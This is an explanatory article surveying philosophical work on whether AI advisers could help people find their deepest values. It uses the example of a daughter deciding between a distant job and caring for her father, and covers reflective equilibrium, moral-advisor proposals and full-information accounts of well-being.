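# Can AI advisers help people discover their deepest values?

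## What does it mean to discover one's deepest values with an AI adviser?

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults about what to do or what to value, while the final choice stays with the person. Many people already use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini this way. A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting across many situations. Philosophers usually take a person's deepest values to be the ones they would stand by after examining them and seeing what those values commit them to. Philosophers call this reflective endorsement. Whether an AI adviser could help someone reach it depends partly on how good the adviser is and partly on what there is to discover, which people disputed long before AI advisers existed.

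### A job offer and a dependent parent

Suppose a woman gets an offer for a much better job in another city, but her frail father depends on her for daily care. She asks an AI adviser what to do. Rahman, Sadek and Desai's *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) opens its experiment on chatbots and human values with a similarly ordinary choice between a better-paid job elsewhere and a partner's wish to stay where they are.

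The daughter is missing some facts. She does not know how fast her father's health will decline, whether a paid carer could do what she does, whether he would agree to move with her, or whether she would still like the job after a year. She is also not sure whether she is staying close because she thinks it is right or because she dreads what the relatives would say. And she has never had to work out whether what matters to her is that someone looks after him well or that she does it herself. Learning the facts might solve the problem, for instance if her father turned out to be keen to move. But if he refuses and the care on offer is only decent, she could have all the facts and still not know what to do.

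She will tell the adviser several sorts of things. Her wish not to spend every other weekend on a train is a preference, a ranking of particular options that a faster train might reverse, whereas the importance she places on family is a value. Rahman and colleagues, who work with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, treat values as goals that hold across situations and whose importance shows only in comparison with other goals. The daughter cares about both advancement and her father, and her choice depends on which she puts first. A person's broad ordering of values usually changes slowly, over years, but the priorities active during a particular judgement shift with the context, so what she reports on the evening of the offer may not reflect what she cares about in general.

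The claim that grown children owe their parents care is a moral judgement. It is about right and wrong, and it would apply to her brother as much as to her. A person's values and moral judgements don't always match. She may value excellence in her work without thinking that morality requires it of anyone, and she may accept a moral claim that hardly moves her.

### Standing by a desire

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, described the mental structure that makes this kind of self-examination possible. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be free of, a first-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. He compared two drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates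 his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win, so when he takes the drug he feels moved by a force that is not his own. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no view about which desire should win. Only the first addict has a second-order volition, which Frankfurt considered essential to being a person.

The daughter wants both to take the job and to stay. If she also wants not to be someone who can be swayed by a salary, she has sided with her desire to stay. Frankfurt called this kind of wish a second-order volition. He allowed that someone may want a thing without being aware of it, or while sincerely believing that they do not, so an adviser could tell her something true about herself that she had missed. His theory explains which desire is hers, but not whether it is worth having. He granted in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and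 "give no serious consideration to what is at stake".

Frankfurt's account also faces a regress. If the daughter disowns her ambition, she can then ask whether she wants to be the kind of person who disowns ambition, and so on. Frankfurt answered that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, no further question about higher-order desires remains. Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, found this arbitrary. He argued that second-order desires are themselves only desires, so bringing them into a conflict adds more competing desires without giving any of them authority.

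Watson proposed a distinction between wanting and valuing instead. A squash player suffering a humiliating defeat may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet place no value on doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Another of Watson's examples closely resembles the daughter's case. A person may feel compunction about moving away from their family when the reluctance comes entirely from upbringing and has no basis in their present judgement of what they should do. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that they would say make up a good and defensible life, if asked when they were calm and not deceiving themselves. His argument seems the stronger one on the regress, and his view has a practical consequence. People deliberating usually ask which course of action is most worth taking before they ask about their desires, and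 an adviser who starts from the options follows that order.

Watson also conceded that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have an articulate conception of the good life. If an adviser asks the daughter for hers, she may not have formed one yet.

The words she forms it in also matter. In *Responsibility for Self*, Charles Taylor (1976) distinguished between weighing desires by how much satisfaction they bring and judging them as noble or base, courageous or cowardly. A man who overeats can see his problem as high cholesterol and a shorter life, or as a loss of dignity. Taylor held that the description he adopts partly shapes what the experience means to him, but that one description can be more faithful to reality than another. Similarly, the daughter can think of the move as giving her father fewer hours of company each week, or as deserting him. She will probably weigh it differently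 under each description, and an adviser has to describe the move in some way when it talks to her.

### Korsgaard's test

In her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) argues that whether a desire gives a person a reason to act depends on whether the person can endorse it. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is really a reason. Citing something else in support of the impulse does not settle the matter, because they can ask the same question about that support. Korsgaard's solution, taken from Kant, is to state the maxim (the act together with its purpose) and ask whether one could will it as a law.

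She borrows an example from Plato in which I refuse to return your weapon. My maxim is bad if I refuse because I want the weapon for myself, but good if I refuse because you have gone mad and may hurt someone, even though the act is the same. The daughter can examine her reasons for moving in the same way. She could tell herself "I will go, because the work is worth doing and my father will be well looked after" or "I will go, because then I won't have to watch him decline", and she may find that she can endorse only one of these.

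For Korsgaard, what a person can will as a law depends on their practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself", such as being someone's friend, an adherent of a religion or a member of a profession. Obligations come from what such an identity forbids. The job case exposes a weak point in the theory, because the daughter is both a daughter and someone whose work is part of who she is. Korsgaard accepts that most people have a jumble of identities, and she expressly sets aside the question of how to negotiate between conflicting obligations. She does argue that one identity is not optional. Anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity as the source of those reasons, and a further argument extends this to the humanity of others. If that extension works, the daughter may not treat her father as if he did not count, but it probably does not settle whether she should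 go.

People can also lose a value by reflecting on it. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer who finds that a dead client made a later will, leaving his money to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. The lawyer could hide the will, and would disapprove of herself if she did. But she has read Hume and believes that this disapproval arises only because unjust acts usually do harm, which this one would not. Once she believes this, she no longer sees her disapproval as a reason, even if she still feels it. Korsgaard then asks why usefulness should move the lawyer any more than disapproval did, since on the lawyer's own view she would need to endorse that inclination too. An adviser might have the same effect on the daughter by explaining that her guilt comes from her upbringing. Even if the explanation were correct, she would still have to decide whether the guilt gives her a reason to act.

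### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium considers a person's convictions as a set, whereas Frankfurt and Korsgaard mostly examine one motive at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* outlines it, a person starts with considered judgements and looks for principles that fit, explain and extend them. When a principle and a judgement clash, the person changes one or the other, and continues until the principles and judgements agree.

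The daughter might begin by judging that a friend did nothing wrong when he found his mother a good nursing home and took a job abroad, but that a cousin did wrong by leaving an uncle with no help. Both judgements fit the principle that children must make sure their parents have good care but need not give it themselves. She then tests the principle on a parent who would be well fed but very lonely. If leaving that parent seems wrong to her, she can amend the principle to require company as well as care, or she can decide that her reaction was mere sentiment and keep the principle.

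In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person matches principles to the judgements they already hold and corrects a few irregularities. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and Norman Daniels favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant background theories from psychology, economics and philosophy, and treats every judgement as open to revision. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this task. Daniels added that, to avoid circularity, a background theory supports a principle only if it rests partly on grounds other than the judgements that already favour that principle. If the daughter's only ground for believing that adults flourish far from their parents is her conviction that she may leave, the belief doesn't support the conviction.

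Rawls also restricted the process to judgements made by someone who is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. The last condition is hard to meet when people use the method on their own lives. The daughter stands to gain or lose a career, so Rawls would have her set aside her judgements about her own case at the start. She can get round this by beginning with other people's cases, as she did with the friend and the cousin. Partly for this reason, Rahman and colleagues had their participants write advice to strangers. They cited research that advising someone else creates psychological distance, which makes people focus more on abstract considerations about what is desirable.

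A second restriction, Rawls's exclusion of judgements in which a person has little confidence, is more doubtful. Critics argue that these may be the judgements most worth keeping. The encyclopedia's example is a person with far-right convictions who feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. Counting only confident judgements would exclude that pull from the start.

Philosophers also disagree about how far the process may move someone from their initial commitments. Catherine Elgin presumes in favour of those commitments, whereas Michael DePaul does not, and he allows for something like a moral conversion. A daughter who began the process devoted to her family and ended it devoted to her work might have reached equilibrium on DePaul's terms, but it would be odd to say without further argument that she had discovered what she valued all along. The difficulty is partly about what the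 method is for. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts Rawls's partly psychological account with Daniels's deliberately non-psychological one. Reaching equilibrium can be a way of learning about oneself if it is meant to describe a person's moral sensibility, but if it is meant to justify principles, it may succeed by changing the person.

### What there is to discover

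"Discover" can mean finding a hidden fact about oneself. The daughter might realise that she has wanted to leave for years and has used her father as an excuse for not applying. This would have been true before anyone pointed it out, and her past behaviour is evidence for or against it. "Discover" can also mean finding a moral truth, for example that children do not owe their parents care in person, which would hold for everyone in her position whatever she wanted. Or it can mean forming a view where one had none. Perhaps she had no ranking of career against care for a case like this, and formed one by thinking about it. She may say afterwards that she now knows what matters to her, although there was nothing definite to know before she reflected. Watson left room for this when he wrote that a person's standpoint need not be completely determinate, and Frankfurt's decisive commitment seems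 more like making a decision than finding an answer.

Moral realism is the view that moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realism denies this. Some anti-realists think there are no moral truths, and others think moral truths depend in some way on people's attitudes or reasoning. A realist can accept discovery in all of these senses, and can accept settling too, since the moral truth might be that the daughter may permissibly do either. An anti-realist must reject the discovery of independent moral truths but can still accept self-knowledge and settling.

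Korsgaard's view does not fit neatly on either side. She agrees with realists that a good maxim has an authority built into its structure, but denies that anyone learns this by finding something "out there in the world". She objects to realism on the grounds that people believe in independent moral facts only because they are already confident that morality's claims are justified, so those facts cannot justify that confidence. A realist may reply that the order in which people form their beliefs does not show what makes those beliefs true.

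These differences affect what an adviser could be right about. An adviser might tell the daughter that, deep down, she puts family first. If there is already a fact about what she values most, the adviser may be right or wrong, and her history can help show which. If the question was still open, hearing this may help make it true.

### Imagined advisers and present ones

Much of the philosophical interest lies in a superintelligent adviser, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in reasoning, forecasting and knowledge. Imagining one is useful because it lets us set aside ordinary ignorance. It could forecast a person's career and her father's health far better than any recruiter or doctor. It could perhaps also predict what she would value if she were fully informed and reasoning well, which philosophers call her idealised values. She could still ask why that prediction should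 bind her now.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people increasingly discuss personal and moral decisions with chatbots. It cites a 2025 Ipsos survey which found that nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice. *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a RAND commentary, cites research in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion and one in eight US adolescents and young adults used chatbots for mental-health advice. None of these figures counts moral questions separately, so they give only a rough idea of how many people bring a chatbot a problem like the daughter's. People also may not act on the advice they ask for. In the experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues, a chat about a charitable gift did not detectably change how much people gave.

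Some people already ask AI systems religious questions, and RAND mentions a chatbot Jesus that hears confessions. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies with a stratified American sample of 695 people. Religious belief and religious engagement both predicted greater openness to seeking moral advice from AI, though this does not establish that religious people actually consult chatbots more often. Zheng and colleagues attribute the link mainly to a general disposition to seek moral guidance from many sources, which suggests that these people would treat a chatbot as one more adviser among several.

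## How could an adviser improve a person's moral reflection?

When people reflect on their own, they make mistakes they would usually admit if someone pointed them out. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) attribute many of these mistakes to ignorance, confusion and bias. They describe a transplant surgeon who learned at 3 a.m. that a car crash had killed a kidney donor. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, he had no time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others.

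Most people, including many moral anti-realists, agree that moral judgements shouldn't rest on ignorance, confusion or bias, and they readily accuse their opponents of all three. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg conclude that correcting these errors holds people to standards they already accept. This seems right for missing facts but is less clear for bias, because their broad definition of bias includes favouritism towards one's family, and the daughter with the job offer may think she ought to favour her father.

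An adviser could forecast consequences, find inconsistencies, ask questions, show how the matter looks to other people, or infer a person's values from their records. These help with different parts of reflective equilibrium.

### Forecasting consequences

Forecasts improve a person's background beliefs. The daughter may think moving would be cruel partly because she expects her father to get worse with a paid carer. If an adviser had good evidence that people in his condition usually do well with one, she might change her mind about the move without changing any of her values.

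*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts with someone who wants to recycle a cup but often falls short of their own standard because they don't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. The paper also cites research showing that people who fear an outcome judge it more probable than it is. A program could estimate the chances of each outcome without that distortion. Its advice to a strict utilitarian would depend only on the expected results, whereas other people would weigh those results against other considerations, such as religious duties.

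Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest testing how much a judgement depends on ignorance by giving survey participants different amounts of information about the same case. If a participant's judgement changes and they regard the new information as relevant, the informed judgement is probably closer to their real values. The idea comes from Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court, who held that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it.

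A forecast cannot settle which outcomes matter. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) points out that IBM's Watson recommended cancer treatments based only on disease-free survival, so it could not take account of what else a patient valued. Similarly, an adviser could predict the father's health and the daughter's salary very accurately but leave out whether he would feel abandoned. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that a working adviser needs some criterion for which facts are relevant, and they let the user choose it. But the daughter may not realise that she cares about her father's loneliness until someone mentions it.

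### Finding inconsistencies

Suppose that the daughter also has an older sister, who moved abroad years ago when their mother was ill and depended on her. The daughter tells an adviser how confident she is in three beliefs:

| Belief | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A child must not leave a dependent parent | 0.8 |
| Her sister did no wrong in leaving | 0.7 |
| People must judge like cases alike | 0.95 |

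If her rule about parents has no exceptions, it directly contradicts her view of her sister. But people seldom hold moral rules that strictly, and she may have applied this one to herself while quietly excusing her sister. Because like cases should be judged alike, that is justified only if the two cases differ in some way that matters. If they don't, at least one of her beliefs is false.

Her numbers conflict as well. When at least one of several beliefs must be false, a person's doubts about them have to add up to at least 1. Hers are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05, which make only 0.55, so she needs another 0.45 of doubt. Probability theory doesn't determine which beliefs she should doubt more. She could lower her confidence in the rule about parents to 0.35, in her view of her sister to 0.25, or in the demand for consistency to 0.5, or she could spread the extra doubt across all three.

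She might prefer to drop a belief altogether. One simple measure of the cost is the confidence that she had in it:

| What she does | Confidence she gives up | What follows for the job |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the rule about parents | 0.8 | The rule no longer stops her from going, though other reasons may |
| Decides that her sister did wrong | 0.7 | The rule stands, and she would do wrong by going |
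| Drops the demand to judge like cases alike | 0.95 | The rule can bind her and not her sister |
| Adds an exception to the rule | Only her confidence in the rule without exceptions | It depends on whether the exception covers her |

By this measure, if she has to drop a belief, she would lose least by condemning her sister. But the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 is small, and she might well give different figures next week. Logic also doesn't force her to keep the belief she would lose most by giving up. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, observe that a person can deny that consistency is good without making a logical error. Valuing consistency is a moral judgement, although few people would want to give it up.

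An exception looks more attractive. When her sister left, the daughter was still at home and took over their mother's care. The rule could be that a child must not leave a dependent parent unless someone else will look after the parent well. This rule forbids less than the original, so she should be at least as confident in it, and she can keep her other two beliefs. But she still has to decide who counts as "someone else". If only a relative counts, she must stay unless her brother takes over the care, whereas she may go if a paid carer counts. Her belief that her sister did no wrong is consistent with both versions.

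To be consistent, the daughter cannot keep all three beliefs as they stand, and she cannot reconcile them by adding an exception that amounts to "unless the child is my sister". But she can still choose among several consistent sets of beliefs, which lead to different answers about the job.

Finding a conflict of this kind helps a person adjust their judgements and principles to fit each other, which is the central process in reflective equilibrium. Giubilini and Savulescu expect something similar to happen when an adviser gives counterintuitive advice. If a user wants to be altruistic by utilitarian standards, the adviser may tell them to give most of their income to charity. The user might come to see large donations as a duty, or settle for giving a third instead of a half. Either would be a step towards narrow reflective equilibrium. The user might also decide that utilitarianism asks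 too much and compare it with other moral theories, which would be a step towards wide reflective equilibrium.

People judge the same act differently on different days, or when the wording or the order of the cases changes. An adviser could reveal these inconsistencies by asking the daughter about her father on several evenings, in different words, and showing her the answers side by side.

### Asking questions

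An adviser who has noticed the conflict about the sister could tell the daughter about it or ask her how her sister's case differs from her own. Lara and Deckers prefer asking. Their Socratic assistant would always let the person give the first and last answers. It would ask questions such as "Is this your last reason?" and check whether the person knows that a word they are using has other meanings. It would also check facts and the validity of arguments, outline what the main ethical theories imply, and point out where a view departs from common sense. It could warn someone that they are too tired to decide well and, once they had decided, advise them on how to carry out the decision.

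Questions help people put their judgements and principles into words. If the adviser asks the daughter what she means by "leaving" her father, she may realise that she has been treating a move two hours away, with a visit every weekend, as if it were emigration. She then revises her judgement herself. Lara and Deckers think this matters because a person who only receives answers need not understand how they follow from their own values, and might decide no better than before if the machine stopped working. Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI can outdo human instruction only if it aims to increase people's capacity to decide reflectively for themselves.

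In 2019 the assistant was a proposal for future software. General-purpose chatbots can now hold this kind of conversation, though they may not ask good questions.

Lara and Deckers want the assistant to start without any values from its designers or its user, but this seems hard to achieve. Ethicists would help configure it, and it would press people to be consistent, which Lara and Deckers treat as a value that a person may or may not hold. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) add in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* that the assistant's stress on logical rigour may leave too little room for emotion in moral reasoning. If it kept asking the daughter for reasons, for example, her affection for her father could seem like a weak argument.

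Better reasoning may also fail to change what people do. Lara and Deckers concede that their assistant would not directly correct strong emotions or a weak will. They hope that good arguments would motivate people to some extent, and that virtual reality could show users more vividly how their choices affect others.

### Other people's views and one's own upbringing

People can move toward wide reflective equilibrium by learning how others see a matter and where their own views come from. Lara and Deckers describe an early teaching program that presented different people's views on the real case of Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and insisted on his right to stop treatment. It showed interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer, his mother and the healthcare staff. From time to time it had the user answer whether the doctors should grant his request, then presented information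 and perspectives that might prompt the user to reconsider.

An adviser could do the same for the daughter by describing how the move might look to her father, her brother, or a carer who sees many families in this position. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would go further and build a model of each participant's moral judgements. A doctor could then learn how many colleagues or members of the public would decide a case differently, and which features of the case explain the disagreement.

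Learning that other people disagree may weaken the daughter's confidence if she had assumed that every decent person shared her view, though it doesn't show who is right. Lara and Deckers cite a study of more than two million people from over two hundred countries, whose judgements about dilemmas involving driverless cars varied significantly between cultural traditions. If judgements about what children owe their parents vary similarly, the daughter might well have held a different view had she grown up elsewhere.

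The daughter's upbringing helps explain her guilt about leaving, but it also helps explain her belief that adults should live their own lives, so an adviser who explained only the guilt would be taking sides. An explanation counts against a judgement when it traces the judgement to something the person considers irrelevant. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of disgust. Research has found that people who are easily disgusted are more likely to condemn homosexuality, although their disgust may not be a response to anything morally relevant. If the daughter finds that she is staying mainly because she dreads what the relatives would say, she can discount that dread by her own standards. But if she is staying because she grew up watching her parents care for her grandmother, she may think that this is how she learned what she owes her father.

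### Inferring values from a person's records

Reflective equilibrium starts from what a person already thinks, but people do not always know what they think. Giubilini and colleagues (2024) propose iSAGE, a personalised language model that developers would train further on material the user chooses, such as private reflections, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires and transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas. It might also draw on calendars, emails and spending. The user could then ask what someone who had made these choices seems to care about most, and the system would give an answer with reasons and a degree of confidence. The proposal is theoretical. Giubilini and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer some preferences from information about a person, but acknowledge that nobody had tested this as a source of self-knowledge or moral guidance.

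People tend to remember their past choices as better than they were. An adviser could use records to correct those memories and to show people where their conduct departs from their stated values. Giubilini and colleagues imagine a user named Alex, who cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE could detect from her calendar that the gaps between her visits home are growing and suggest video calls before her trips. It could also tell her that over the past year family has become less important to her than career.

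Alex's calendar can be interpreted in two ways. She may value her family as much as ever and be failing to live up to that, or her values may have changed, in which case her conduct matches them and she has nothing to put right. More calendar entries might not settle the question, since her employer decides how often she travels. Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing raises the same problem for the daughter. She may have looked after her father for years out of devotion, or because nobody else offered. A record of what she did is evidence about her values, but she still has to say whether she stands by what she did.

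Giubilini and colleagues also warn that an environmentalist who learns how far they have fallen short might give up on the cause. They add that users might attend only to the parts of themselves that a system can measure, and that a prediction about someone's character might be partly self-fulfilling.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg avoid some of the ambiguity by asking people to choose in hypothetical cases. Participants decide which of two patients should receive a kidney when, for example, one has more dependants and the other a longer life expectancy. They can also choose to flip a coin, which suggests they see no significant difference between the patients. The method uses choices because people seem better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much weight each should have.

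A program could learn the surgeon's pattern of judgements from hundreds of such conflicts, correct it for ignorance, confusion and bias, and predict what he would say at 3 a.m. if he were thinking clearly. If he disagreed with the prediction, he would have a reason to think again. The weakness of constructed cases is that the choice affects no one, whereas the daughter's record at least shows what she did when she had to give something up.

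### Who supplies the values?

The published proposals combine these forms of help and differ most in where the adviser gets the values it works from. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed an AI that would monitor the conditions under which people make decisions, alert them to their biases, and advise them based on their own values. According to Lara and Deckers, the user would choose values from a list the system provides and rank them by importance.

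Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their artificial moral advisor on the "ideal observer", which the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952 in a theory of what moral statements mean. On this theory, roughly, to call an act wrong is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with disapproval. Firth's observer has six features:

- It is omniscient about non-ethical facts.
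- It is omnipercipient, which means that it can imagine and use all of those facts at once.
- It is disinterested.
- It is dispassionate.
- It is consistent.
- It is otherwise a normal person.

Unlike Firth's observer, who would give everybody the same verdict, the artificial moral advisor would give conditional verdicts, such as "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". It would be disinterested by default, but the daughter could instruct it to count her father's welfare above a stranger's. Users could state their principles or let the system work them out by asking questions. They could also pick a version that experts had prepared, such as one for Catholics who want to follow the Church's teaching but don't know how it applies to their case. A panel of experts would set some minimum limits for all users, such as a ban on advice to kill or steal.

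Many critics of Firth object that a dispassionate observer would miss something essential to morality. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions are partly shortcuts for calculation and partly a way to notice what matters, and that software could do both more reliably. They concede that software could not replace the feeling of approval that, on a view going back to David Hume, a person must have to endorse any advice.

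Savulescu and Maslen also hope that their AI would eventually move people towards more objective moral codes, as an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". This fits badly with their claim that it respects autonomy because it works from the user's own values. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, is more open about wanting to persuade. He finds their proposal too weak to guide behaviour, and suggests a system that presents users with arguments from theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism.

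| Proposal | Who supplies the values | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Savulescu and Maslen's moral AI | The user, by ranking a list that the system provides | Whether to take the advice |
| Artificial moral advisor | The user, or experts in a tradition that the user picks, within limits that other experts set | Whether to take, adjust or reject the advice |
| Socratic assistant | The user, during the conversation, though experts help to choose the tests | The first answer and the final judgement |
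| iSAGE | The system, by inference from the user's records | Whether to accept the description and the advice |

The advice the daughter gets could depend on how the adviser learns her values. If she ranks family above career on a list, it will probably tell her to stay, largely because of that ranking. If a system infers her values from ten years in which she stayed, it may advise her to stay longer because of those years. Lara and Deckers object that once users have fixed their values, the proposals of Savulescu and his co-authors do little to make them question those values. This objection seems to apply more to the ranked list than to the artificial moral advisor, which could at least surprise its user.

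### Objections from moral psychology

Liu and colleagues argue that the artificial moral advisor wrongly assumes that people have a stable set of moral values. They cite research on two systems in the brain, one that attaches learned values directly to actions and one that estimates what an action will lead to. Each system's influence varies with experience, time and the complexity of the task. Judgements also shift with how a question is framed, and values can change quickly after an event such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder. So no one could ever enter their true values into the advisor free of bias. Liu and colleagues consider this variability useful because people have to respond to new situations.

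Giubilini and colleagues accepted much of this when they designed iSAGE. They criticised earlier proposals, including Giubilini and Savulescu's own, for treating personal morality as static, and they meant iSAGE to follow a person's values as they change. That answers the worry about outdated values, but it doesn't show which changes a person should welcome. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have a better answer for changes that come only from wording. They propose predicting what a person would judge after seeing the question put both ways. The daughter should respond to the news that her father has had a fall, but she probably wouldn't want her answer to depend on whether the adviser writes "relocate" or "move away". A description such as "deserting him" is harder to set aside, because on Taylor's view it could be the more faithful one.

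Liu and colleagues also expect people to follow advice that suits them and reject the rest. They cite studies in which people's willingness to act on an AI's judgement depended on whether it matched their existing moral and political intuitions. An adviser that learned from these reactions might start telling users that they were already right. Giubilini and Savulescu rely on counterintuitive advice to make people reflect, so people's ability to ignore it is a serious problem for their proposal.

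An adviser could make its advice harder to dismiss by giving the reasons for it. The daughter can dismiss "you should stay" without an argument, but to answer the point about her sister she has to say which of her beliefs is wrong or how the cases differ. She could still invent a convenient difference or close the chat.

A further objection goes back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. A person needs a standard to tell good moral advice from bad, and someone who already has that standard hardly needs the advice. The objection is strongest against a bare verdict, which the daughter could check only by redoing the reasoning herself. It is weaker against the other kinds of help, because recognising something is often easier than finding it. She had not noticed that her beliefs about her sister and her father conflict, but she can see the conflict once an adviser sets the beliefs side by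 side.

Liu and colleagues compare the user to a young man Jean-Paul Sartre describes, whose position is close to the daughter's. He is torn between fighting in a war and staying with his mother, who lives only for him. If he consults a priest, he already has a good idea of what the priest will advise, so he has partly chosen his answer by choosing his adviser. He must then decide whether to follow the advice. The comparison fits a user who picks the Catholic version of the artificial moral advisor, but it fits less well when the user cannot predict the advice. Sartre's point that advice cannot relieve a person of the decision applies in both cases, and all four proposals leave the final decision with the user.

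Liu and colleagues see more promise in a narrower adviser for doctors. Hospitals have trained ethicists and large stores of patient records, and medical ethics has shared principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Doctors would still respond to the advice with the same biases as anyone else. The daughter lacks even shared principles, and she and her brother may disagree about what they should be.

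## Why should what you would value after ideal reflection guide you now?

All these kinds of help assume that the daughter's judgement improves as she learns more and reasons more carefully. At the limit, an adviser might tell her that if she knew every relevant fact and reasoned without mistakes, she would want to take the job. She may not want to take it now, and she could fairly ask why the wishes of someone who doesn't exist should count for more than her own. Several philosophers answer that something is good for her because this ideal version of her would want it.

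### The full-information view

The full-information view fits in one sentence:

> Something is good for a person if and only if, and because, their fully informed and rational self would want their actual self to want it.

Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that, on views of this kind, the informed self's desires make something good for a person and are not merely evidence that it is good. A doctor's opinion, by contrast, can be excellent evidence that a patient has pneumonia, but it doesn't give anyone pneumonia. The desires also have to belong to a version of the person whose good is in question, unlike the reactions of Firth's ideal observer, who judges for everybody.

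Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of asking people who know both options which one they prefer. Henry Sidgwick later described the desirable as what a person would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like.

The formula refers to two selves because the informed self may not need what the actual self needs. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Similarly, a fully informed daughter would not need a trial month in the new city, because she would already know how it would go, but she might well want the actual daughter to try one.

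Four versions of the view have been especially influential, and they don't all define the same thing:

| Version | What it defines | Ideal conditions | Whose wants count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Brandt, *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) | "Good", as what it is rational to desire | Repeated, vivid exposure to the available information | The person's own, after the exposure |
| Railton, *Facts and Values* (1986) | A person's own good | Full and vivid information, with no errors of fact or of reasoning about means | The informed self's, on behalf of the actual self |
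| David Lewis, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) | Value | The fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing | Those of "us", meaning the speaker and people with similar dispositions |
| Michael Smith, *The Moral Problem* (1994) | Reasons for action | All relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires | Those that all fully rational people would share about what to do in the person's situation |

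Brandt called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy. According to the summary in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988), the person draws on the science of their day, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and repeatedly pictures every piece of information that could affect a particular desire. If the daughter did this and her wish to stay faded, Brandt would call the wish irrational. He limited the information to what was available, so he would not count an illness in her father that no doctor could yet detect, whereas Railton would.

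Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it, an idea much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. On Lewis's account, the daughter must be able to imagine accurately what caring for her father, or leaving his care to someone else, would involve, but she need not know every fact about it. Smith's standard is the most demanding, because his fully rational person also revises their desires until they form a unified whole, as in reflective equilibrium. He thought that people who did this would end up agreeing. If they wouldn't, his analysis implies that nobody has reasons of the kind he described.

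### The case for it

The view explains how people can be wrong about their own good. Sobel imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. He also imagines someone who has no wish to taste pineapple but would love it. If only actual desires determined what is good for people, the marriage would be good for her and tasting pineapple would not be good for the other person. Informed desires seem to give the right answer in both cases.

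The full-information view can explain why a desire is mistaken without claiming that happy marriages and pleasant tastes are good whatever anyone wants. If the daughter longs for the new job, not knowing that she would spend half her time making people redundant, then on this view her desire is mistaken because she would not want the job if she knew. This explanation doesn't require a list of what makes a life go well or an argument that her life would fall short of it.

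The view also keeps a person's good connected to the person. Railton thought it would be intolerably alienating to tell people that something was good for them if it could never engage them, even once they understood it. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle describes a similar intuition that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends.

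Some objections misread the theory. Shaver pointed out that a fully informed person could still be weak-willed and choose badly. Sobel replied in a 1997 review for BEARS, Brown University's electronic review service, that the theory is based on what the informed person would prefer, not what they would choose.

More importantly, Railton's theory and the part of the debate that Sobel joined are limited to a person's own good. The daughter might learn that leaving would be better for her and still think she owes it to her father to stay.

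### Can one mind know every life it might lead?

To compare all her options, the informed daughter would have to know vividly what each is like. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. In his best-known example, someone who has experienced many of the possible first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone. He also considered a self who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But a person's standards change from life to life, and it isn't clear that someone with all those memories would have one settled standard for ranking the lives.

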